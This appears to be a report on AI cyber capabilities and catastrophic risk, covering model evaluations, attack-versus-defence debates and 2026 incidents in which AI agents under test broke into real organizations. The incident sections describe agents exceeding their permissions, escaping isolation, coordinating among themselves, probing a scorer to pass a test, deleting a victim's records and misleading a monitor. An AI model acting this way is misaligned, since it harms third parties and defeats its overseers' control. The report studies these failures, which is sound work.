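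The framework links its Critical level to catastrophe because a model that could break into all software might let a single actor hack military or industrial systems. OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm" is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be an enormous disaster, though well short of a major war or a pandemic. The Critical level describes what a model can do and doesn't include an estimate of how likely anyone is to use it for such an attack.

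OpenAI's main published evidence comes from tests led by human experts. Astra broke out of the protective layer around a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that Astra can do this kind of work "across many well-protected systems", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

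The public examples support a slightly narrower claim. They cover browser software and an operating system, which run on a vast number of machines, but no power station or payment network. They show exploit development, which satisfies the first condition, but provide little evidence about a complete attack on a defended organization. OpenAI also rated its own model. The rating was inconvenient for the company, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. But Schneier pointed out when Anthropic restricted Mythos that hinting at dangerous abilities can raise a company's valuation.

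The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI now considers the safeguards sufficient for release. It is giving the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses separate software to catch misuse.

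### Taking over a whole network

An exploit often gives an attacker access to only one computer. To do serious damage, the attacker has to move from machine to machine, collecting passwords and permissions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether AI models can do this alone. The attack has 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, which has about 20 machines in four separate sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

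Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a month later a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on the computers that control industrial equipment. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the Cooling Tower network.

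Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and if it succeeds in 6 of 10, anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. The improvement between the two versions of Mythos on The Last Ones could therefore be luck, though Mythos's success at Cooling Tower makes that less likely.

The larger problem is that the simulation starts each attempt inside the network, so the model doesn't have to break in. Nobody monitors the network, it has no defensive tools, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended organizations once it has access, but AISI can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

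Monitoring doesn't have to be very good to help a lot, provided that it covers the whole attack. For a rough calculation, suppose that all 32 steps are independent and equally hard. A model that finishes 60 percent of its attempts would then succeed at each step about 98.4 percent of the time. If a security team also had a 5 percent chance at each step of noticing the intruder and removing it, the model would finish only about 12 percent of its attempts. But an attacker who tried twenty such companies would still have about a nine in ten chance of taking over at least one, so a defence that works well for one company may do much less for a country.

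Some real intrusions suggest that AI can also carry out attacks outside the laboratory. Adkins and her co-authors describe a criminal whom Anthropic caught in August 2025 using Claude to break into networks, harvest passwords, choose which data to steal and write the extortion emails. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test, though no one had asked them to. We can't tell from these cases how often such attempts fail.

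AISI also measures progress by the length of task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the figure was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

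AISI doesn't know whether the two models belong to a new, faster trend, because the test is nearly too easy for them. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time. Most of the task times are experts' guesses, and just over a third of the tasks have timed attempts. The estimate for the period before Mythos is fairly stable, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI limits how much text a model may process per task, which keeps results comparable but understates what the latest models can do. These results don't measure how quickly models are improving against a network with defenders, which AISI plans to test next.

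### Repeating the attack

A skilled human team can attack only a few organizations at once. AI could remove that limit, partly because each attempt is cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one attempt at The Last Ones at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These models are all weaker than Mythos, so the figures don't show what a successful takeover would cost. They do suggest that an attacker could afford thousands of attempts if cheap models reach Mythos's level.

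GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro have open weights, so their developers can't monitor how people use them, ban criminals or withdraw the models, and users can remove the safety training. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

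With a gap of 4 to 7 months, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would have been on the internet between August and November. AISI warns against such predictions because open models may not be able to repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made. Its caution is supported by a later test, in which AISI and its American counterpart examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model that set a new record among open models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was still far behind those models on offensive tasks. It helped with exploits and attacks without refusing.

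The UK's NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to the end of August 2026. Of these, 337 needed its help, and 80 were nationally significant. The NCSC saw attackers using AI, but none of that use "enabled a new class of attack", according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began in one of four familiar ways, such as a deceptive email or the misuse of a real account.

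These figures give sceptics fair grounds to think that AI has changed less than the laboratory results suggest. But the NCSC's reporting year ended the day before OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, and victims often can't tell whether an intruder used AI. Old methods can also do more damage if attackers use them far more often. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) makes roughly this argument, judging that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

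Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, warned in November 2026 of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents". He blamed flaws that organizations had tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find and use on a huge scale, as ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports. The agency expects AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years, probably including a ransomware attack, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*. This forecast is about how often attacks will happen, so an attack on a water company would count even if nobody lost their water supply.

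### Does attack or defence gain more?

Whether more attacks will mean more damage depends on how much defenders gain from the same technology. In October 2025 Heather Adkins, who leads security engineering at Google, Gadi Evron and Schneier argued that attackers already had the advantage and that AI threatened to "tip the scales completely". They worried most about how little time defenders would have to install patches. Attackers can learn where a flaw is from the published patch, and organizations have long assumed that they would have a while to install the patch before anyone exploited the flaw. Researchers have now shown that AI can quickly reproduce hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information. If an organization takes 30 days to install a patch and an attacker needs one day to write an exploit, the organization is exposed for 29 days.

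Their essay also describes how defence might catch up. AI could first make people who look for software flaws more productive. Companies could then routinely search their software for flaws, and software makers could fix flaws before selling their products. Eventually organizations might patch programs they had bought without waiting for the maker, though it is unclear who would be liable if one of these patches broke something. They call all of this speculation, including the parts about attackers.

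By the following spring Schneier was more hopeful about the long run. In Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), he and Barath Raghavan expect defence to benefit more "eventually, probably", perhaps after "a few years of constant hacks". His earlier warning assumed that defenders wouldn't change their methods, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. The new forecast is close to that of Diffie and Song, who expected attackers to stay ahead for four to six years.

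The best argument for defence is that a repair is permanent. Attackers can no longer use the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed, and any flaw they find is useful only until somebody repairs it. If software makers run the best models on every product before release, attackers may find very few flaws left.

A commenter on the essay objected that AI may be good at finding some flaws and bad at finding all of them, which would favour attackers. The objection depends on whether the two sides find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 100. If both use similar models and find the 100 easiest, the defender can repair everything the attacker knows about. If each finds 100 at random, they will have only about 10 in common, and the attacker can still use the other 90. The published results don't show which case is closer to the truth. Aisle reproduced Anthropic's findings with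 other models, but this is only weak evidence of overlap because a flaw is easier to find when you know it is there.

Flaws are also harder to repair than to find. An attacker can use an exploit that works only half the time, but a patch can't break half the computers it reaches, so large organizations test patches before installing them. Schneier isn't confident that AI will be as good at repairing flaws as at finding them. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers old flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

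Some equipment is very hard or impossible to repair. Schneier and Raghavan expect phones, browsers and the big internet services to do well because their makers can update them quickly. They are more worried about cars, electrical transformers and the old systems that banks and airlines still run. Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell told ITPro that older operational systems may be unable to run modern security controls. Having 4 to 7 months to prepare, which is plenty for a browser, is of little use to the owner of a control system that is a decade overdue for replacement.

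Unequal security budgets make this worse. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that the usual debate about attack and defence ignores most companies, which depend on old software and have few security staff. Well-equipped firms may be able to prove mathematically that their programs are free of certain flaws, while the rest struggle to install patches. The NCSC expects a similar divide, with weaker organizations becoming more attractive targets.

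Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about different systems, but the old systems matter most for catastrophic risk because power, water and transport depend on them. Schneier and Raghavan recommend defences that don't require patches: putting such equipment behind strict, constantly updated firewalls and giving each part of a network only the access it needs. An intruder then has to get through an up-to-date firewall before reaching the old equipment. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* adds that AI can help with this hardening and with spotting intruders. These measures are mostly old and well understood, but Horne complains that organizations haven't paid for them.

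### When services stop

Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* quotes a speech in which Horne said leaders may have to explain why they ignored the warnings "when food isn't on the shelves, when lights aren't on". No AI-driven attack has yet caused anything like that on a national scale. Two earlier events show how far one failure can spread, and an insurance industry scenario estimates how much worse it could get.

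| Event | Reach | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Companies in dozens of countries | About $10 billion |
| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | 8.5 million computers | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies |
| Lloyd's payments scenario (hypothetical) | The world economy | $3.5 trillion over five years |

NotPetya was a destructive program that Russian military hackers released against Ukraine. They hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread by itself through the networks of any company with an office there. It looked like ransomware, but paying didn't bring the files back. The victims included the drug maker Merck and the shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion, usually cited as the highest for any cyber attack.

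The CrowdStrike outage was an accidental class break. The security company sent its customers a faulty update, and their Windows computers crashed and wouldn't restart. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. The update affected only one product, which had a modest share of the market. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers.

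Neither event came close to a catastrophe. NotPetya would have had to cost at least ten times as much to reach even OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, and a hundred times as much to reach $1 trillion. More importantly, both events damaged data but left ships, aircraft and factories intact. People could do part of the work by hand, and Maersk kept most of its cargo moving while its computers were down. Organizations that hadn't been hit kept operating and could help the others.

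In 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, published a scenario with researchers at Cambridge in which an attack on a major payments system disrupts business around the world. The central estimate of the loss is $3.5 trillion, 350 times the cost of NotPetya, and the most severe version reaches $16 trillion. Spread over five years, the central loss is about $700 billion a year, a little under 1 percent of world output. That would be a painful slowdown, but economies have recovered from worse. Because the estimate measures lost output from a hypothetical attack, it doesn't show whether such an attack is feasible, or how many people would die if hospitals or food suppliers couldn't pay for what they needed.

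A long and widespread power cut would be more dangerous than a payments failure, because water pumps, telephones and hospitals all need electricity. AI might make such a power cut more likely by letting an attacker break into many different control systems at once. The Cooling Tower result is a first sign of this ability, but the simulation has no defenders, and attacking a national grid with hundreds of real sites would be much harder than attacking one simulated site. Operators can keep manual controls and separate their networks so that an intruder who takes over one site doesn't also gain control of the next.

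### When recovery fails

Recovery worked in both real cases. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in little more than an hour, and nearly all the affected computers were running again within ten days, although staff had to restart many by hand. Maersk rebuilt its systems in about the same time, partly through luck. NotPetya had wiped almost every copy of the records that controlled access to Maersk's network, but one survived because a power cut in Ghana had taken an office there offline.

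Nobody was trying to stop these recoveries, but victims of an AI-driven attack might have to recover while the attacker interfered. CrowdStrike's customers had one known fault and one known remedy. An attacker with a capable model could use a different flaw against each organization, attack the backups first, and return while staff were rebuilding. Victims would call in the same people to repair their systems, and there might not be enough of them. Nobody has demonstrated an attack like this, and it would have to keep working for weeks against defenders who knew it was happening. The defenders could disconnect systems entirely, which is costly but very hard to defeat from outside.

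The attacker would also need to want this result. Criminals need victims who can pay, and a state that shut down another country's power supply would risk a war. If the NCSC is right that AI won't change what attackers want, these deterrents should mostly hold. They don't restrain a small group that wants destruction for its own sake and has so far lacked the skill. OpenAI's framework refers to catastrophe from "unilateral actors", which seems to mean groups like this. Deterrents can also fail during a war, when shutting down the enemy's power supply may be the purpose of the attack.

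AI that gets better at the early links raises the overall risk only up to a point. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first four links together have a 10 percent chance of happening each year. If they happen, there is a 1 percent chance that essential services stop across a whole country, and then a 1 percent chance that recovery fails. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then 0.001 percent. If AI makes the first four links certain, that rises to 0.01 percent, and it can't go higher unless the last two links also become more likely.

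Alarmed practitioners think that the last two will get worse, because each serious attack is another chance of a failure that spreads, and a hundred in a year would exhaust the people who do the repairs. Less alarmed practitioners expect essential services to become harder to knock out as organizations adapt to frequent attacks. Recovery exercises provide evidence on this disagreement, which AISI's simulations do not. Cynthia Overby of Rocket Software, commenting on the NCSC's review, advises organizations to assume that incidents will happen and to rehearse their response. An electricity company that has practised restarting without its usual computers knows roughly how long it would take, and a government could combine such results to work out how many simultaneous failures the country could cope with.

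## AI systems that exceed their permissions

In 2026, AI agents broke into organizations that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI disclosed incidents within about two weeks of each other, all of which occurred during tests of how well AI models can hack. Some people see these incidents as lapses in testing, of a kind that network defenders have dealt with for decades, while others see them as early evidence of loss of control.

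### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a website where organizations share AI models and data, disclosed an intrusion. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had been running several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

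OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, including over 90 percent of the 533 agents that were already on the board at least four hours before it began. Nearly all the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5 percent ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

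The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Many were stuck on tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. They had found other ways to produce the required answer, but their written reasoning assumed that an automated scorer would check their method. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent, and finding solutions or attempts for about 30 percent. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver.

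OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, although the agents had treated such a check as a risk. They could have passed by submitting what they already had.

The figures on motive are less reliable than the counts of agents and messages. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes, thought it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the agents' activity in May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

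### Anthropic's tests and the UK's

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test and left the connection open.

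In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In a fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran in the hour or so it was available. In the sixth, an internal research model compromised one company and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic could reach two of the three organizations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

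In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July, while the two companies were still investigating theirs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, did no real-world harm.

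AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off some of the models' safeguards. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online.

AISI counted attempts in 10 of 122 runs, about 8 percent or one in 12, while Anthropic's first search found one successful break-in for every 23,500 runs. These rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI included failed attempts and all its agents had internet access, while Anthropic counted only successes, in runs where Claude could have got online. AISI's figure also comes from only two hacking challenges, and even for those, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 14 percent. Neither figure measures how often an agent will exceed its permissions while doing office work.

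### An ordinary security failure?

A less alarming interpretation is that these incidents were failures of isolation, access control and test design. NotPetya also spread to companies far from its intended victims, and nobody concluded that the program had escaped human direction. Penetration testers, hired by organizations to attack their own systems, can stray into someone else's network if the contract is vague, and the usual response is to fix the contract and the network.

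Much of the commentary for security professionals focused on OpenAI's monitoring and response. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to significant gaps in the company's monitoring and governance. IANS, which advises corporate security teams, adds that its experts still want to know what standards and controls the industry should adopt. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were leaving their test environments. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant that was.

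OpenAI gave its own account of the incident at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlighted OpenAI's statement that it had asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. A network defender would recognize this as a monitoring failure, because the victim responded before the company whose computers were attacking it.

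Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, was also fairly calm. He told Fortune (2026) in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do. He said this before the outside investigators had published the agents' reasoning. His account is stronger evidence against malice than against loss of control, because a system can do serious harm while pursuing a harmless goal.

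The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes Anthropic's incidents to the supply chain for tests, because one outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic's first judgement was similar. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, and alignment means that the model behaves as people intend.

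### Or an early loss of control?

Anthropic revised its July judgement within about six weeks. That judgement had relied on what the models wrote while working, and Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that were shown the same computer output without the history were much more likely to identify it as real.

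Anthropic now describes the behaviour as two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. It is also somewhat less reassured by the internal model that stopped on its own, because that model kept attacking most of the time when researchers reran it from the same situation. Anthropic still found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task, and it doesn't think the incidents were a new kind of failure.

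OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and said that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, agreed in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling it "a major warning shot" and saying it might be the last one we get. Cotra evaluates AI and isn't a security practitioner. Adi Shamir is a security practitioner, and AI agents already terrified him in March, but he was worried about agents that people give their files to, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face incident took access that nobody had given them.

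AISI was also surprised by the severity of the "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" it found, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

Pinsent Masons mentions commentators who wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off the companies' powerful products. This seems unlikely because Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI knew it was involved, and AISI, which has no model to sell, reported an incident of its own.

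### Sorting the evidence

| Fact | Reading it favours |
|---|---|
| A misconfiguration gave Anthropic's models internet access | Ordinary failure |
| OpenAI didn't act on signs it had seen in May | Ordinary failure |
| 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved | Ordinary failure |
| Agents recognized that Hugging Face was off limits and continued | Loss of control |
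| Agents that should have been isolated organized joint projects | Loss of control |
| Agents rebuilt the message board after OpenAI wiped it | Loss of control |
| The companies had switched off safeguards for the tests | Both |
| The agents were pursuing success in an assigned test | Both |

The comparison with a penetration tester fits Opus 4.7 well. Anthropic did not tell the model which systems were off limits, and it mistook a real company for its target because the names matched. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A human tester might have made the same mistake, though a good one would have checked with the client first.

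In the Hugging Face case, the instructions told agents to use one particular weakness in one target, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that they were going beyond this. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A human tester who wrote that in an email could face legal action. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person to the hacking, none of which did so.

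A worm is also a poor comparison, because it only repeats what its author wrote, and defenders can stop it by closing the flaw it uses. OpenAI made a similar fix in early July, when it closed one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system that hosted the first message board, which erased the messages. By 8 July, agents in new runs had found another way onto the internet and built another board, and they can't have learned how from the erased messages. Closing the first route did not remove the model's tendency to look for others, and OpenAI found that this kind of probing had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

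Coordination between agents is the behavior hardest to reconcile with ordinary security practice. It may have carried over from training, as OpenAI thinks, since the company trains its models to work in teams on some tasks. But some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could only help others. Another agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real systems, then dropped the objection when a second agent posted "GO". Access controls normally assume that a system's owner grants permission, but these agents accepted it from each other.

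A few agents refused to take part because the attack was unethical. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access, and obeyed when a fellow agent vetoed the email as social engineering, the manipulation of people to get information. The veto was inconsistent, since agents on the board were breaking into a company at the time. Such scruples rarely changed what agents did.

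The missing safeguards support both readings. OpenAI reports that its production setup can make a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. Someone who favours the first reading will say that the ordinary controls work and OpenAI should have left them on, while someone who favours the second will worry about a model that behaves well only with the controls on. Deployment size also matters. A single agent was enough to start the message board, and a hundredfold reduction would still have left about 12 of the 1,200 agents on it.

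The two readings differ most clearly over whether better isolation would solve the problem. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned, and nothing in the incidents suggests otherwise. AISI's agents had been given internet access, so they had no barrier to break. The first reading explains how the agents reached real systems in both cases, but not why Mythos 5 kept going. In the Hugging Face incident, however, OpenAI had tested its barrier, and the agents got through it using previously unknown flaws. That incident is therefore the main evidence for an early loss of control.

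### How far this was from a catastrophe

None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone or stopped an essential service. The incidents were limited by how long the agents ran, whether the agents could keep going after an interruption, what resources they had, and how easily people could stop them.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, from the discovery of working credentials on 10 July until the company cut the agents off on 13 July. Anthropic's runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of work. Both are short compared with the weeks of sustained interference needed to stop a country from restoring its power supply. But the behaviour behind the attack went on for much longer. An agent left the first message for others on 12 May, and OpenAI didn't begin shutting down the test until 19 July, 68 days later. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident.

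The agents' ability to persist is harder to judge. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of them stopped at once, including all eleven that investigators identified as the main coordinators. The investigators think an outside process probably killed them, but don't know why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The agent that founded the board had passed its notes to a successor with more computing time left, so the group could survive losing one member, but it didn't recover from losing so many coordinators at once. Because this was an accident, it doesn't show what agents would do if they expected a shutdown and had time to prepare. Anthropic says Claude never copied itself out of its test environment.

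The agents got nearly all their resources from the companies testing them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing time to run for days, and the attackers could have done nothing without it. They also acquired more resources themselves, including a foothold on a cloud service that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. In the sample of 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials. Money was harder to get. Mythos 5 tried several ways to raise enough for a phone number and failed. An AI system that had to buy its own computing power would need far more money, and none of the incidents tested whether one could earn or steal that much.

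People stopped the agents fairly easily once they noticed them. Hugging Face revoked their access, and some of the remaining agents waited for it to come back. AISI ended its tests, quarantined the environments and disabled access to the models on the day it spotted unusual data leaving its systems. Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on the day it began its search. This was possible because the agents were running on computers that the companies controlled. Agents that had moved to strangers' machines would be much harder to switch off.

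The Hugging Face agents were acting outside human direction, as in a loss of control, but people could easily stop them. The harm was only partly reversible. Hugging Face could replace its credentials, but nobody can make private data secret again once agents have copied it into a public dataset, as GPT-5.6 Sol agents did with some test data. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.7 deleted records belonging to the company it attacked.

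Detection was therefore the weak point, and the companies have since tested it. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved those monitors after the break-in, knowing what had happened, so they might do worse on a different kind of incident. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. Another set, which reviews transcripts afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause any activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

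Researchers have done less testing of what the agents might do in worse circumstances. In Anthropic's simulations of its incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did the same about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems. The outside investigation at OpenAI didn't cover whether the agents would have done anything more harmful, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The runs were also ended from outside, so they don't show whether an agent that had gone this far would obey an order to stop.

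An outside review from November comes closer to judging catastrophic risk, but it concerns a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, though METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this danger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that the review is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents, and reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. Anthropic finished training three more internal models between July and October, and it's unclear whether people would find those as easy to stop.

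## Who bears the burden of proof: arguments from security practice

People who agree about what happened in the Hugging Face incident can still disagree about what it implies about the risk of catastrophe, partly because they disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Security practice has one rule that would require AI companies to show that their systems are safe, and another that would require the people who fear a catastrophe to show how one would happen.

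### Ciphers and software flaws

Cryptographers presume that a new cipher is weak. Its designers publish it, and cryptographers trust it only if other people spend years attacking it and fail. HAWK's designers withdrew their signature scheme over an attack that is still impractical at full size, without waiting for anyone to forge a HAWK-512 signature.

Vulnerability researchers put the burden of proof on whoever claims a flaw. They expect a proof of concept, a working demonstration that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Their slang for this rule is "POC or GTFO" (proof of concept or get out). The pseudonymous writer lc defends it in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, an essay aimed at people who argue about AI risk in the abstract. According to lc, it is far too easy to invent an attack that a competent software engineer will believe, and most such attacks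 fail on some small detail, often because a defender thought of them first.

lc's main example is an imaginary conversation from the 1980s about fingerd, a small network program. A critic worries that an attacker could send it an overlong message and overwrite its code. The developer offers to make the code unwritable, and both go away satisfied. If the developer had insisted on a demonstration, the critic would have spent eight weeks building one and discovered that the real attack works differently. The message overwrites a note of where the program should go next and sends it to instructions hidden in the message itself. Making the code unwritable does nothing about that. A real worm spread through fingerd in 1988, so the critic was right that a flaw existed and wrong about nearly everything a defender needed to know. Even with the demonstration, lc admits, attackers would eventually have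 found a way around the better defence.

Each rule suits the consequences of error in its own field. A cryptographer who trusts a bad cipher may expose years of traffic and never find out. Delaying a new cipher does little harm because the old one usually still works. But a software company could receive any number of reports of imaginary flaws, and each would take up an engineer's time. Anyone who reports a flaw can usually get a copy of the program and test the claim.

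Vulnerability researchers relax their demand for a working attack when they know a type of flaw well. Mozilla's developers have treated some Firefox crashes as security problems without one, because the crashes showed signs of memory corruption. They presumed that somebody could exploit at least some of these bugs with enough effort, since attackers had exploited many similar ones before.

Cryptographers sometimes act on a threat long before anyone can demonstrate it. They held a conference on post-quantum cryptography in 2006, when the best demonstration of Shor's algorithm had factored the number 15. They already had a proof that the algorithm would break RSA on a large enough machine, but nobody has a comparable proof about loss of control of AI.

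AI doesn't fit either field neatly. Its failures might be as widespread and as hard to reverse as a broken cipher's, but people can also imagine endlessly many of them. And no one can meet the demand for a demonstration of the most serious claims. One reader of lc's essay wouldn't even want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence, and suggested the softer rule that people without a demonstration should admit they're unsure.

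### AI as an untested cipher

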